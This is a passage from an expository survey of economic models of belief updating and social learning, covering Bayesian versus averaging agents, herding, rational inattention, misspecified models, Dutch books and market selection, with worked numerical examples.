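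The share of averagers can determine whether a large group learns. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that if people can report only yes or no, a fixed share of them are averagers and small clans remain common, then some people stay wrong for ever, however large the network. With the villagers' mix of averagers and Bayesians, about 1.7% of three-person clans consist entirely of averagers who all saw a misleading ball, compared with about 0.3% with the students' mix. Bayesian agents outside such a clan can't correct its mistake. The problem comes partly from the yes-or-no reports, since averagers who can pass on exact numbers also pass on small changes of opinion and don't get stuck in this way.

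Clans seem to be common in real life. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated yes-or-no averaging on maps of who talks to whom in 75 Indian villages, with opening signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, between 20% and 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45% did. They advise governments to get people from different groups talking to each other, as well as to spread information widely.

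### Bayesian groups can fail too

A group of Bayesian agents would not always do better, because they can settle on the wrong option by copying earlier choices, as in the herding model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which people toss a coin when they are indifferent. With the two decks of cards, a single person who draws one card picks the wrong deck a third of the time. An endless line of Bayesian agents ends up copying the wrong choice two times in seven, or about 29%. If people could see each other's cards, the group would eventually choose the right deck.

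Bayesian agents who act repeatedly and keep receiving new signals learn the truth, but only at a limited speed. If the chance of a mistake in round t shrinks roughly in proportion to e⁻ʳᵗ, then r measures the speed of learning. A thousand people who shared equally good, independent signals would have an r a thousand times that of one person. If they see each other's actions but not each other's signals, the slowest learner's r can't exceed the limit that Brandl found, and replacing averagers with Bayesian agents doesn't raise that limit.

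A simple rule can get close to it, though. In a large group where everyone sees everyone else, people can follow their own past signals when those strongly favour one answer, and otherwise copy the most popular action of the previous round. Brandl designed this rule for a planner who wants the whole group to learn fast, so self-interested people might not adopt it. Letting rational agents see their neighbours' signals too would help, but the limit would then depend on the largest number of neighbours anyone has, and most people in a social network have few.

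Some naive rules succeed where Bayesian agents herd. In *Sequential Naive Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank, 2021), people again choose one after another, but each sees only how many earlier people chose each option. They treat the proportion who chose deck A as their prior probability of deck A, and update it by Bayes' rule when they see their own card. They then choose deck A with a probability equal to their posterior, a practice psychologists call probability matching.

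If 70 of the first 100 people chose deck A, the next person starts with a 70% belief that the deck is A. An *a* card raises this to 82%, and a *b* lowers it to 54%. If the deck really is A, two cards in three are *a*'s, so on average the person chooses deck A with a probability of about 73%. The same calculation gives an increase from any starting proportion between 0 and 1, so the share of correct choices tends to rise slowly. Arieli and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct choice approaches certainty whenever signals carry any information, and that probability matching is the only way of choosing that guarantees this when priors are set this way.

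Matching probabilities helps the group but makes each person less likely to choose correctly. Someone who gives deck A a 70% probability would be right 70% of the time by choosing it, but only 58% of the time by matching probabilities. The random choices are useful to others because they continue to reflect people's own cards. If everyone picked the likelier deck, people's cards would stop affecting their choices once more than two-thirds of earlier people had chosen deck A.

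A rule that uses more information can do worse. Suppose each person treats every earlier choice as if it depended only on that chooser's own card. After 70 choices of deck A and 30 of deck B, the next person infers a surplus of 40 *a* cards and puts the odds on deck A at about a trillion to one, even though almost all of the earlier people may have been copying the first few. Arieli and colleagues prove that learning fails under this rule whatever the signals are and however people turn their beliefs into choices.

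In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) studied the same mistake when people see only some of the earlier choices. Such people reliably learn the truth only if nobody has too much influence, but early choosers usually have too much because so many others see their choices, directly or indirectly. Extra links make this worse by giving people more chances to count the same opinion twice.

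They tested this prediction with 260 groups of 40 people, who guessed one after another. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in half the groups (the sparse networks) and a 75% chance in the other half (the dense networks). In the sparse networks, the last eight people in each group were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no guesses, compared with only 5.7% more often in the dense networks. A rational model can't explain why more information would help so much less. Over all 40 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, because those near the front of the line guessed better in the dense networks.

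## Bayesian agents with costly attention or a wrong model

Many economists prefer a smaller change to the standard model than replacing Bayes' rule with averaging. They keep the Bayesian agent but either make information costly for her or give her a list of possible explanations that omits the true one. The theorist can then use the standard tools to work out which mistakes she makes.

### Costly attention

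Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what a person observes can affect her actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that can carry only so much information per second. In a later survey, *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, he suggested that this limit could explain some of the delays that matter in macroeconomics and finance.

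Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is minus the sum of p × log p over all the possibilities. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely possibilities, 0.33 if one of the two has a probability of 90%, and 0 if the agent is certain. Information reduces entropy on average, so a theorist can charge the agent for the reduction:

cost = λ × (entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the posterior),

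where λ is the price of a unit of information. For someone who learns by asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions, this is roughly a charge per question. She can ask about anything, in as much or as little detail as she likes.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out how such an agent chooses among separate options. If option i is actually worth vᵢ, she chooses it with probability

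wᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / sum over j of wⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ).

The weight wᵢ is the probability that she will choose option i, averaged over the situations she thinks possible. It depends on her prior and λ, but not on what the options are actually worth this time. If she can't tell the options apart beforehand, the weights cancel, which leaves the logit formula that economists already use to describe choices in many fields.

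One of their examples involves buses. Suppose a traveller knows that either the red bus or the blue bus is fast, with equal probability, and that a fast bus is worth 1 to her and a slow one 0. If λ is 0.5, she takes the fast bus with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Her information costs about 0.16, which leaves her with an expected payoff of 0.72. Finding out for certain which bus is fast would leave her with 0.65, and guessing would give her 0.5.

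If λ were 1, she would take the fast bus only 73% of the time. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving λ, so she gives the choice more attention when more is at stake. She couldn't do this if her capacity were fixed, as it is in Sims's 2003 model.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 again, only the red bus runs, and the alternative is a train worth 0.6 for certain. The train looks better beforehand, so the bus has a weight of only 31%. She takes the bus 50% of the time when it is fast and 12% when it is slow. If the train were worth more than about 0.72, she would take it without learning anything about the bus.

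Economists had usually derived the logit formula by adding random noise to people's valuations, without a clear reason for choosing the distribution the formula needs. The standard formula also treats duplicates oddly. If a bus and a train are equally good, it gives each a probability of one half, but adding a second, identical bus raises the buses' combined probability to two-thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, a traveller who knows that the two buses always run at the same speed ignores the second one.

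### Deciding how much to think

The traveller has to compare every possible way of learning about the buses, which is harder than choosing a bus. If thinking is costly, this comparison should be costly too. She should therefore first decide how much effort to spend on it, which is harder still, and so on without end. The economist John Conlisk pressed this regress objection in the 1990s against models that treat thinking as one more cost to optimise. Simon had made the related point that people who are searching generally don't know the costs they would need to put into the calculation.

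Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the regress need not make such models incoherent. Under suitable conditions, the series of ever-higher problems has a limit, and a theorist can treat the agent as choosing optimally there, although the traveller still has no way of finding the answer.

A more practical reply is that people can learn how much attention to pay without calculating it. Someone who takes the bus every morning can find out by trial and error how much checking is worthwhile, and she doesn't need to get it exactly right. With λ at 0.5, if she checks enough to be right 80% or 95% of the time, she can expect 0.70 after attention costs, compared with 0.72 at the optimum. The reply is much less convincing for someone buying a house, who gets few chances to practise.

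Researchers can also test the formula without knowing how people arrive at their choices. Matějka and McKay show that it restricts the ratio of two options' choice probabilities. For example, how often people choose the red bus relative to the train shouldn't change when only a third option's payoff changes. But even if people's choices pass such tests, the model still assumes that the traveller has a prior over the speeds of all the buses, so costly attention doesn't help solve the problem of large worlds.

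### Becoming certain of something false

An inattentive agent may know little but interprets what she knows correctly, whereas an agent with a misspecified model can reach wrong conclusions even with unlimited evidence.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes it lands heads either 30% or 80% of the time and starts with even odds between the two. Each head multiplies the odds on 30% by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.31. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds on 30% are about 800,000 to 1.

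Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version of the general result, which the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966. As evidence accumulates, a Bayesian agent's belief concentrates on whichever candidates have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. To calculate a candidate's divergence, take each outcome's true probability, multiply it by log(true probability / candidate's probability), and add up the results. For the coin, this gives

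0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

for a heads rate of 0.3, and 0.223 for a rate of 0.8. The divergence is the average amount of log-likelihood that a candidate loses to the truth on each toss. Over many tosses the law of large numbers makes the candidate with the smaller loss win.

This agent would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and at that price she would lose 20 cents per ticket on average. Counting the heads would show that a rate of 30% is wrong, but she uses Bayes' rule only to compare the candidate rates on her list, so she never finds this out.

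If two candidates fit equally well, the agent's belief never settles. For example, if a coin is fair but her candidate heads rates are 25% and 75%, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 3. She will keep switching forever between being almost certain of 25% and almost certain of 75%.

### When actions affect the evidence

The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent does, but a firm's price affects what it learns about its customers. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's idea to cases where people's actions affect the evidence they see. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person plays her best strategy given her beliefs, and she believes only in the candidates that best fit the evidence her own and others' strategies produce. If people's candidates include the truth and the evidence is enough to identify it, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

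One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge $2 or $10. On average he sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the low price brings in $68 and the high price $20. He believes that sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. The line through the true figures has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

If he always charges $2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3, which implies that he would sell 10 units at $10 and take in $100, so he raises the price. If he always charges $10, the lines that fit imply that he would take in $54 to $60 at $2. That is more than the $20 he is getting, so he lowers the price again. He can't settle on either price. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, he charges $10 one time in 36, and the line that then fits best makes the two prices look equally profitable.

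Another example is Tversky and Kahneman's story about an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Suppose performances vary purely by chance. A student who has just done badly will usually do better next time, whatever the instructor does, but the instructor doesn't allow for this. If he criticises everyone below average, those students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and he credits his criticism. The students he praises get worse by the same amount.

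He therefore begins to criticise some good performances. If his loss from unfairly criticising a performance is twice the amount by which it beat the average, he ends up criticising about 81% of performances. The evidence still seems to support him, because the students he criticises improve by 0.33 standard deviations on average and the few he praises get worse by 1.43.

Some wrong models still lead to the right choice. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, tax rates rise with income. Someone who thinks the government takes the same share of every dollar will work too much, because they mistake the average tax rate for the rate on the last dollar earned, which is higher. Someone who assumes a fixed charge plus a constant rate on each extra dollar is also wrong, but they learn the correct rate on extra income at the level they actually earn, and so work the right amount.

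Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their framework allows a great many wrong models, so the theorist still has to decide which one people hold. Fudenberg and Lanzani, in *Which misspecifications persist?*, narrow the choice by supposing that models spread when they lead to better actions. A wrong model can still survive competition from one that fits the evidence better but leads to worse actions.

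### A cautious agent can predict better

A Bayesian agent draws the strongest conclusions that her list of candidates allows, which is a disadvantage when the list omits the truth. Bervoets and colleagues studied conservative updating, in which the agent moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, in steps that shrink as evidence accumulates. If a coin is fair but her only candidates are heads rates of 0.3 and 0.8, this agent ends up 60% confident in 0.3 and 40% confident in 0.8. Her forecast probability of heads is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, the true rate.

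To see why small steps matter, suppose an agent is almost certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.3 and puts only a tiny probability on 0.8. A Bayesian multiplies that tiny probability by about 2.67 after a head and 0.29 after a tail. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.76, so it shrinks towards zero if heads and tails are equally frequent. An agent who moves only 1% of the way to the Bayesian posterior multiplies it by 1.017 after a head and 0.993 after a tail, or 1.009 for the pair, so it grows.

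Underreaction of Grether's kind doesn't have this effect. An agent who gives the evidence weight c multiplies the tiny probability by 2.67ᶜ after a head and 0.29ᶜ after a tail. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.76ᶜ, which is below 1 for any positive c. With a c below 1, which some statisticians recommend as a safeguard, the doubt shrinks more slowly, but the agent still becomes mistakenly certain of 0.3.

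The general theorem needs two conditions on the steps:

- They must add up to infinity, or the agent might stop moving before she reached the right mixture. Steps of 1/n², where n counts the observations, fail because they add up to only about 1.64.
- They must shrink to zero fast enough for luck to average out. Formally, the sum of e^(−k/step) must be finite for every positive k, which requires the steps to shrink somewhat faster than 1/log n.

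Steps of 1/n and 1/√n meet both conditions. If the steps are small but constant, the belief keeps fluctuating, mostly near the best mixture.

The proof splits each change of belief into its average and a random remainder. The remainders cancel out in the long run, so the average change determines where the belief goes. When the agent puts 50% probability on a heads rate of 0.3, the Bayesian posterior after one more toss averages 52.5%, so the belief tends to rise. When the agent puts 90% on it, the posterior averages 87%, so the belief tends to fall. The average change is zero at 60%.

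Bervoets and colleagues show that this average movement always improves the agent's forecasts, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. An agent who was completely certain of either candidate would also keep her belief, because no evidence could change it. The hardest part of the proof is to show that a belief that comes close to such certainty moves away again.

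If the best mixture consists of a single candidate, the cautious agent ends up with the same belief as the Bayesian. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, both become certain that the chance of heads is 0.8. *Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, 2010) had already shown that agents who underreact in this way eventually learn the true explanation if it is on the list, as long as each step doesn't depend on the next observation.

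But better forecasts don't always give the agent a better answer to the question it cares about. Suppose a signal points to the true state two-thirds of the time, and the agent thinks it does so 90% of the time. A Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious agent stops at 71%. If the agent instead thinks the signal points to the true state only 10% of the time, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious agent still gives the true state a 29% probability.

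A committed Bayesian could reply that the agent would have reached the correct forecast if she had put every heads rate between 0.3 and 0.8 on her list. Adding the missing candidates is easy with a coin but may be hard with a complicated model. Suppose someone studying health assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated, when people who eat well also sleep well. Every candidate on the list is then wrong, but a mixture of one in which both are usually good and another in which both are usually bad contains the connection. The cautious agent can find such a mixture while calculating only with the simpler candidates.

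### A wrong rule or a wrong model

An agent who multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each *a* card may have the wrong updating rule or may think the decks are 60% and 40% *a*'s. Bohren and Hauser, in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show how to translate between the two descriptions. They split a misspecified model into an updating rule and a forecast of the agent's own future beliefs. They also work out when a rule and a forecast correspond to a misspecified model, and prove that this model is unique.

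The forecast is necessary because two agents can update identically and still expect different things. Suppose an agent with the wrong model and an agent with the wrong rule have each seen one *a* and put the probability of deck A at 60%. For both, another *a* would raise it to 69% and a *b* would lower it to 50%. The agent with the wrong model puts the probability of another *a* at 52%, so she expects her next belief to average 60%, which is what she believes now. The agent with the wrong rule knows the true proportions, so she puts the probability of another *a* at 53.3% and expects her next belief to average 60.3%. No Bayesian agent could expect her belief to rise, whatever her model, so this rule and forecast together cannot be translated into a Bayesian model.

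Even when the translation exists, it can be awkward. In Bervoets and colleagues' translation of conservative updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule but thinks the candidate heads rates are closer to her current forecast than they are. Suppose she is evenly split between rates of 0.3 and 0.8, and each toss moves her beliefs only a tenth of the way to the Bayesian posterior. She then updates exactly like a Bayesian whose candidates are 0.525 and 0.575. But her forecast changes after the next toss, and the candidates change with it, so it is hard to call them a fixed view of how the world works.

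When a biased updating rule can also be described as Bayesian updating with a misspecified model, the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience. According to Bohren and Hauser, an updating rule makes the bias explicit, and researchers can estimate it from the beliefs people state. A misspecified model is complete, so theorists can apply general results to it. But some behaviour doesn't fit any single model, whether correct or misspecified. For example, if a person becomes more confident in deck A whichever card she sees, her updating isn't Bayesian under any assumed card proportions.

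### How people weigh competing models

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, found that many people hold beliefs of this kind. In April 2024 they ran an online experiment with 300 people in the United States. Two "robots" each proposed how to fill bags A and B with six purple or orange balls. The computer randomly picked one robot to fill the bags, then randomly picked a bag and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball but not which robot or bag had been picked, and gave the probability that the ball came from bag A.

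They also saw the correct answer under each robot's proposal, so they only had to combine two numbers. In one task, the first robot put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, and the second put five in A and one in B. The table shows what different rules predict for this task, and how many of the guesses in all seven tasks came within two percentage points of each rule's prediction.

| Rule | Probability of bag A after a purple ball | After an orange ball | Share of all guesses |
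|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the robot that fits the ball better | 83% | 62.5% | 33% |
| Give both robots equal weight | 54% | 40% | 18% |
| Use only the robot that fits the ball worse | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% | 8% |

The most common rule was to put full weight on the better-fitting robot. In this task, someone who follows that rule becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball is drawn. Some participants saw both colours for the same pair of robots, and in half of these cases no single model could have produced both of their answers under Bayes' rule.

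A Bayesian agent with a misspecified model also comes to rely on the best-fitting candidate, but only after a great deal of evidence, whereas these participants did so after one ball. Most of them lacked the caution that helps the conservative updater, though those who gave both robots equal weight were too cautious.

Individual guesses clustered around answers other than the Bayesian one, and over 40% of participants used the same rule in all seven tasks. The average guess was only about five percentage points from the Bayesian answer, so averages alone could make people look nearly Bayesian. People who used only the worse-fitting robot were probably trying to pick the better one and made a mistake, since few used the worse one consistently.

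Aina and Schneider gave participants each robot's prediction, so the experiment shows how people weigh explanations rather than how they come up with them. But the main result held when participants had to uncover the predictions themselves, and also when they weren't told the odds of each robot being chosen. Another version added a third robot whose prediction in one task was the correct Bayesian answer, and participants still most often chose the robot that best fitted the ball.

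## What is lost when Bayes' rule is given up

Someone who becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball comes out is making an obvious mistake. The fault is harder to identify in a rule like conservative updating, which always moves beliefs in the direction of the evidence and often fits people's answers better than Bayes' rule does. Economists who distrust such rules have four main complaints. An agent who follows one may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. There are too many rules to choose from. People may change their rule when the government changes its policy. And anyone whose rule is bad may lose wealth in markets.

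### A bet that loses either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes David Lewis's method for constructing one against an agent who plans to depart from Bayes' rule.

Suppose twelve cards are about to come out of one of the two decks, and Ann does all the calculations correctly beforehand. A sample of eight *a*'s and four *b*'s has a 12.7% chance of appearing, and if it does, the probability of deck A will be 94%. But when Ann actually sees such a sample, she goes by how it looks and says 70%. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two things before the draw:

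- For 94 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the deck is A. He refunds the price if the sample is anything other than eight and four.
- For 3.04 cents, a side bet that pays 24 cents if the sample is eight and four.

If that sample appears, he offers 70 cents for the ticket, and she accepts.

| Ann's gain or loss, in cents | Sample is eight and four | Any other sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 70 − 94 = −24 | 0 |
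| Side bet | 24 − 3.04 = +20.96 | −3.04 |
| Total | −3.04 | −3.04 |

Ann considers each of these trades fair when she makes it. Without the side bet she would lose 24 cents about one time in eight and nothing otherwise, and the side bet turns this into a small loss in every case. If she overreacted to the sample instead, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of each trade. He cannot guarantee a loss in this way for an agent who plans to follow Bayes' rule.

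Ann's preferences are dynamically inconsistent. She makes a plan that covers every possible sample, but when one appears, she no longer wants to follow the plan. To predict what she will buy before the draw, a theorist has to decide whether she knows that she will change her mind. To say whether a policy makes her better off, the theorist has to decide which of her two valuations counts.

But the bookmaker must know in advance how Ann will revise her beliefs. If she has no fixed rule and might just as easily say 99% after the draw, he can't tell which side of the bets to take. She can also refuse to bet, and a friend who made the bookmaker's trades in reverse would give her a certain gain of 3.04 cents. The encyclopedia describes a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that even an agent who follows Bayes' rule can face a sure loss if the reports she might receive overlap, so that more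 than one of them could be true.

The example also assumes that Ann's advance price is correct. Someone who says 70% because eight out of twelve looks like about 70% might well offer 70 cents for the ticket beforehand, and then there is no gap to exploit. Kahneman and Tversky's lottery experiments, which Schweighofer-Kodritsch describes, provide some evidence on this. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of people took the 3,000. Another group made the same choice in advance, knowing there was a 75% chance that the game would end first and pay nothing, and 78% chose the 3,000. But when a third group saw the second group's options described as a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, only 35% chose the 3,000. So people chose in advance much as they would have chosen later, but chose differently when the same gamble was described another way. These lotteries involve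 no learning about an unknown state, so they are only a rough guide to how Ann would behave.

Competition also protects her, although a monopolist could still exploit her. If one bookmaker pays 70 cents for a ticket worth 94, a rival can profitably offer 71, and the bidding should continue until the price is close to 94. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if she badly misjudges her own future behaviour.

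### An agent who foresees her own updating

Ann falls for the scheme because she doesn't anticipate what she will do. The self-aware agent that Epstein and colleagues describe knows that she will compromise between the correct response to the evidence and a tempting one:

belief she acts on = α × correct posterior + (1 − α) × tempting belief,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well she resists. If the temptation is to stay at 50%, an α of 0.45 gives the answer of 70%.

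Resisting is unpleasant, and its cost is (1 − α)/α times what she gives up according to the tempting belief. Suppose the sample is eight and four, she owns the ticket, and someone offers her 60 cents for it. She acts as if the ticket were worth 70 cents, so she keeps it. But under the tempting belief it is worth only 50, so she feels that she is turning down 10 cents. Resisting therefore costs her 0.55/0.45 × 10, or about 12 cents. Looking ahead, she values a ticket that comes with this offer at 82 cents instead of 94. If she expects an offer of just over 70 cents, she knows she will accept it, so she values the ticket at about 70.

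Foresight protects this agent from the original scheme, because she won't pay the bookmaker 94 cents for a ticket that he can offer to buy back. She would pay that much only if something prevented her from selling. But if she already owned the ticket and expected the 70-cent offer, she would pay up to 3.04 cents before the draw for a promise that nobody would make it, so someone could still profit by charging her for that promise.

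A theorist can remove the inconsistency completely by having the agent plan with the same beliefs on which she will later act. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, does this for a conservative updater who trades in a market. She knows how she will respond to each piece of news, so she would price the conditional ticket at 70 cents from the start. Full consistency therefore makes her a Bayesian about whole sequences of events, but only relative to a peculiar set of models that change with everything she has seen. Massari calls working these models out directly "a nearly impossible cognitive task".

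### Too many ways to depart from Bayes

Giving up Bayes' rule means replacing a single rule with an unlimited choice of alternatives. The worry is that a theorist who can pick a rule after seeing the data can explain anything. In 1980 the macroeconomist Christopher Sims wrote of the "wilderness" of irrational expectations and bounded rationality. Thomas Sargent, another macroeconomist, took up the phrase in a 1993 passage that the economics lecture site QuantEcon reprints.

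Three different models can explain the median answer of 70% in the twelve-card problem. Grether's rule fits it with a c of 0.31, conservative updating fits it with a g of 0.45, and a Bayesian agent who thinks that the decks are 55% and 45% *a*'s would give the same answer. Keeping these numbers fixed gives different predictions for the sample of forty *a*'s and twenty *b*'s. Grether's rule and the Bayesian with the wrong model both predict 99%, while conservative updating predicts about 73%. The actual median was 70%. Conservative updating with g at 0.45, a value fitted to only one median, comes within five percentage points of all six that Kahneman and Tversky reported. It might do much worse when the cards arrive one at a time.

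Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, recommends that a new theory extend an existing model by adding a parameter, one value of which reproduces the old theory, as c = 1 and g = 1 reproduce Bayes' rule. The new theory should also be portable from one setting to another. Researchers can then estimate how far people are from the standard model and check whether the same parameter value works elsewhere. Grether's c meets the first requirement but largely fails to be portable, because its value changes so much between problems.

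Bayesian theory also allows more freedom than it seems to. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv showed in 2016 that if an experimenter doesn't know how people interpret the evidence, Bayes' rule excludes very little of what they might say. It becomes properly testable only when the experiment's design settles what the evidence means. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Blume and Easley write in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that assuming investors maximise expected utility with some subjective beliefs puts no restriction on how the prices of simple securities move. Epstein and colleagues compare their freedom to choose the agent's bias with the freedom Savage's theory allows in choosing beliefs.

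Bayesian models in economics make sharp predictions mostly because theorists add a common prior or assume that people's beliefs are correct. Economists have agreed on these additional assumptions, but so far they have no comparable agreement about which bias to assume.

### When the policy changes

Economists are often asked to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models then in use were unsuited to this. As Uneasy Money's *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* explains, the estimates in those models depended on what people expected under existing policies. A new policy would change those expectations and make the estimates unreliable.

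Many of the models used adaptive expectations, in which people correct part of their last error:

new forecast = old forecast + γ × (what happened − old forecast).

This can work well when inflation moves up and down around a stable average. But suppose that γ is ½ and the government starts raising inflation by one percentage point every year. If people keep using the rule, their forecasts will soon be two points too low and will stay that way for as long as the policy lasts. People would most likely notice the trend and start forecasting differently, but an economist who treats the rule as fixed would conclude that the government can surprise them for ever.

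Macroeconomists responded by assuming rational expectations, which means that people in a model forecast what the model itself predicts, so their forecasts change when the theorist changes the policy. This assumes much more than Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian agent whose prior gave no weight to steadily rising inflation would also keep making mistakes. Sargent (2008), in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, notes that modern theories of how a government should shape expectations put special stress on the assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs.

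Sometimes a simple rule leads to rational expectations. Sargent and others, notably George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja in *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001), study agents who behave like statisticians and re-estimate their forecasts as data come in. This approach is called adaptive learning. For example, suppose that farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so that the price in dollars turns out to be

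24 − 2 × expected price.

The rational expectation is $8, since it is the only forecast that comes true. Farmers who always expect last year's price never reach it. If they begin by expecting $9, the price is $6, then $12, then zero. Other farmers expect the average of all past prices, counting their first guess of $9 as one of them. They also see a price of $6, but then they expect $7.50. The next price is $9, which brings the average to $8, and their forecasts are right from then on. If the weather also affected the price, they would approach $8 more gradually.

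Like players who use fictitious play, these farmers have a misspecified model, because they treat the average price as fixed when their own forecasts affect it. In simple models of this kind, averaging still leads to the rational expectation if a $1 rise in everyone's forecast raises the actual price by less than $1. Here it lowers the price by $2, so the condition holds. In a speculative market where the same rise in forecasts raised the price by $1.50, forecasts would move away from the rational expectation.

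Adaptive learning only partly answers Lucas's critique. Farmers who have averaged fifty years of prices will give the first price under a new subsidy a weight of about 2%, and will take decades to adjust. They can adjust faster by giving recent years more weight, but then random events will keep disturbing their forecasts. The best compromise depends on how often policy changes, so a theorist can't safely treat the weights as fixed either.

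Rational expectations has a different gap. It describes people who have already adjusted to a new policy, but not how they adjusted. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* recounts that Sargent wanted a theory of this transition, which the reformers of Eastern Europe lacked in 1989. He looked for one by replacing rational agents with "artificially intelligent" ones that learn.

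### Do markets eliminate people with wrong beliefs?

Friedman defended rationality with the billiard player analogy and also by arguing that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profits. Other economists made the same argument about investors. If this argument is correct, theorists can ignore behavioural rules when they study markets in the long run, because the people who use those rules will have no money left.

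*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on a fair coin by buying tickets that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. Every round, they both save the same fraction of their wealth and spend it on tickets. Ann correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50% and spends half of her savings on heads. Bob believes it is 60% and spends 60% of his on heads. Splitting their savings in proportion to their beliefs is optimal if their utility is logarithmic.

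A head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 0.5/0.6, and a tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, so a head and a tail together multiply it by about 1.04. If they start with equal wealth, after 100 heads and 100 tails Ann has about 59 times as much as Bob. The price of a ticket on heads is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents and moves towards 50.

Neither Ann nor Bob ever learns anything, but their shares of wealth change just as a Bayesian agent's probabilities for a 50% coin and a 60% coin would. Such a market also goes wrong when a Bayesian agent would. If nobody in it has the right belief, the price settles on the belief with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

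Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a more general result for traders who choose how much to save. If they all have the same discount factor, which measures how much they care about the future, the accurate predictors prosper and the market drives out the inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Other things being equal, these markets favour Bayesian agents whose priors include the truth and, among those, the ones with fewer parameters to learn. Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

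Other things are often not equal. Patience can make up for error, because a trader's survival depends on

log(discount factor) − divergence of the trader's belief from the truth,

and the trader with the highest total wins. Bob's divergence is about 0.02. If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.98, he ends up with all the wealth despite being wrong about the coin.

In incomplete markets, wrong beliefs can even help a trader survive. *If You're so Smart* includes a case where optimists push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders prefer to spend their money now. This is the best choice for them, but they save so little that they eventually disappear from the market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that selection against wrong beliefs works in economies where either endowments or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result can't be extended much further.

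Selection can also be slow. Even though Bob's error is large, Ann needs about 108 rounds to acquire 90% of their combined wealth if they start with equal amounts. If they traded once a year, that would take over a century, and new investors with new mistakes would keep arriving in the meantime.

These results are mostly about wrong beliefs, but a trader with a non-Bayesian rule may still end up with the right ones. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian traders with traders who use no-regret rules. A trader's regret is the logarithm of the wealth she would have had under the best fixed division of her money, minus the logarithm of her actual wealth. She survives only if her regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount. A no-regret rule requires only that average regret per round vanish, which does not guarantee survival.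 If a trader's regret exceeds a Bayesian's by ½ log *t* after *t* rounds, her average regret still vanishes, but after a million rounds she has only a thousandth of the Bayesian's wealth.

The Bayesian wins this contest only if her prior contains a finite number of models and one of them is true. If her prior omits the true model, she falls behind by a roughly constant amount each round, and the no-regret trader ends up with all the wealth. The same happens if her prior includes the true model but she makes tiny random errors in weighing her prior against new data. Easley and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that follows the Bayesian strategy but switches to a no-regret rule if it falls too far behind.

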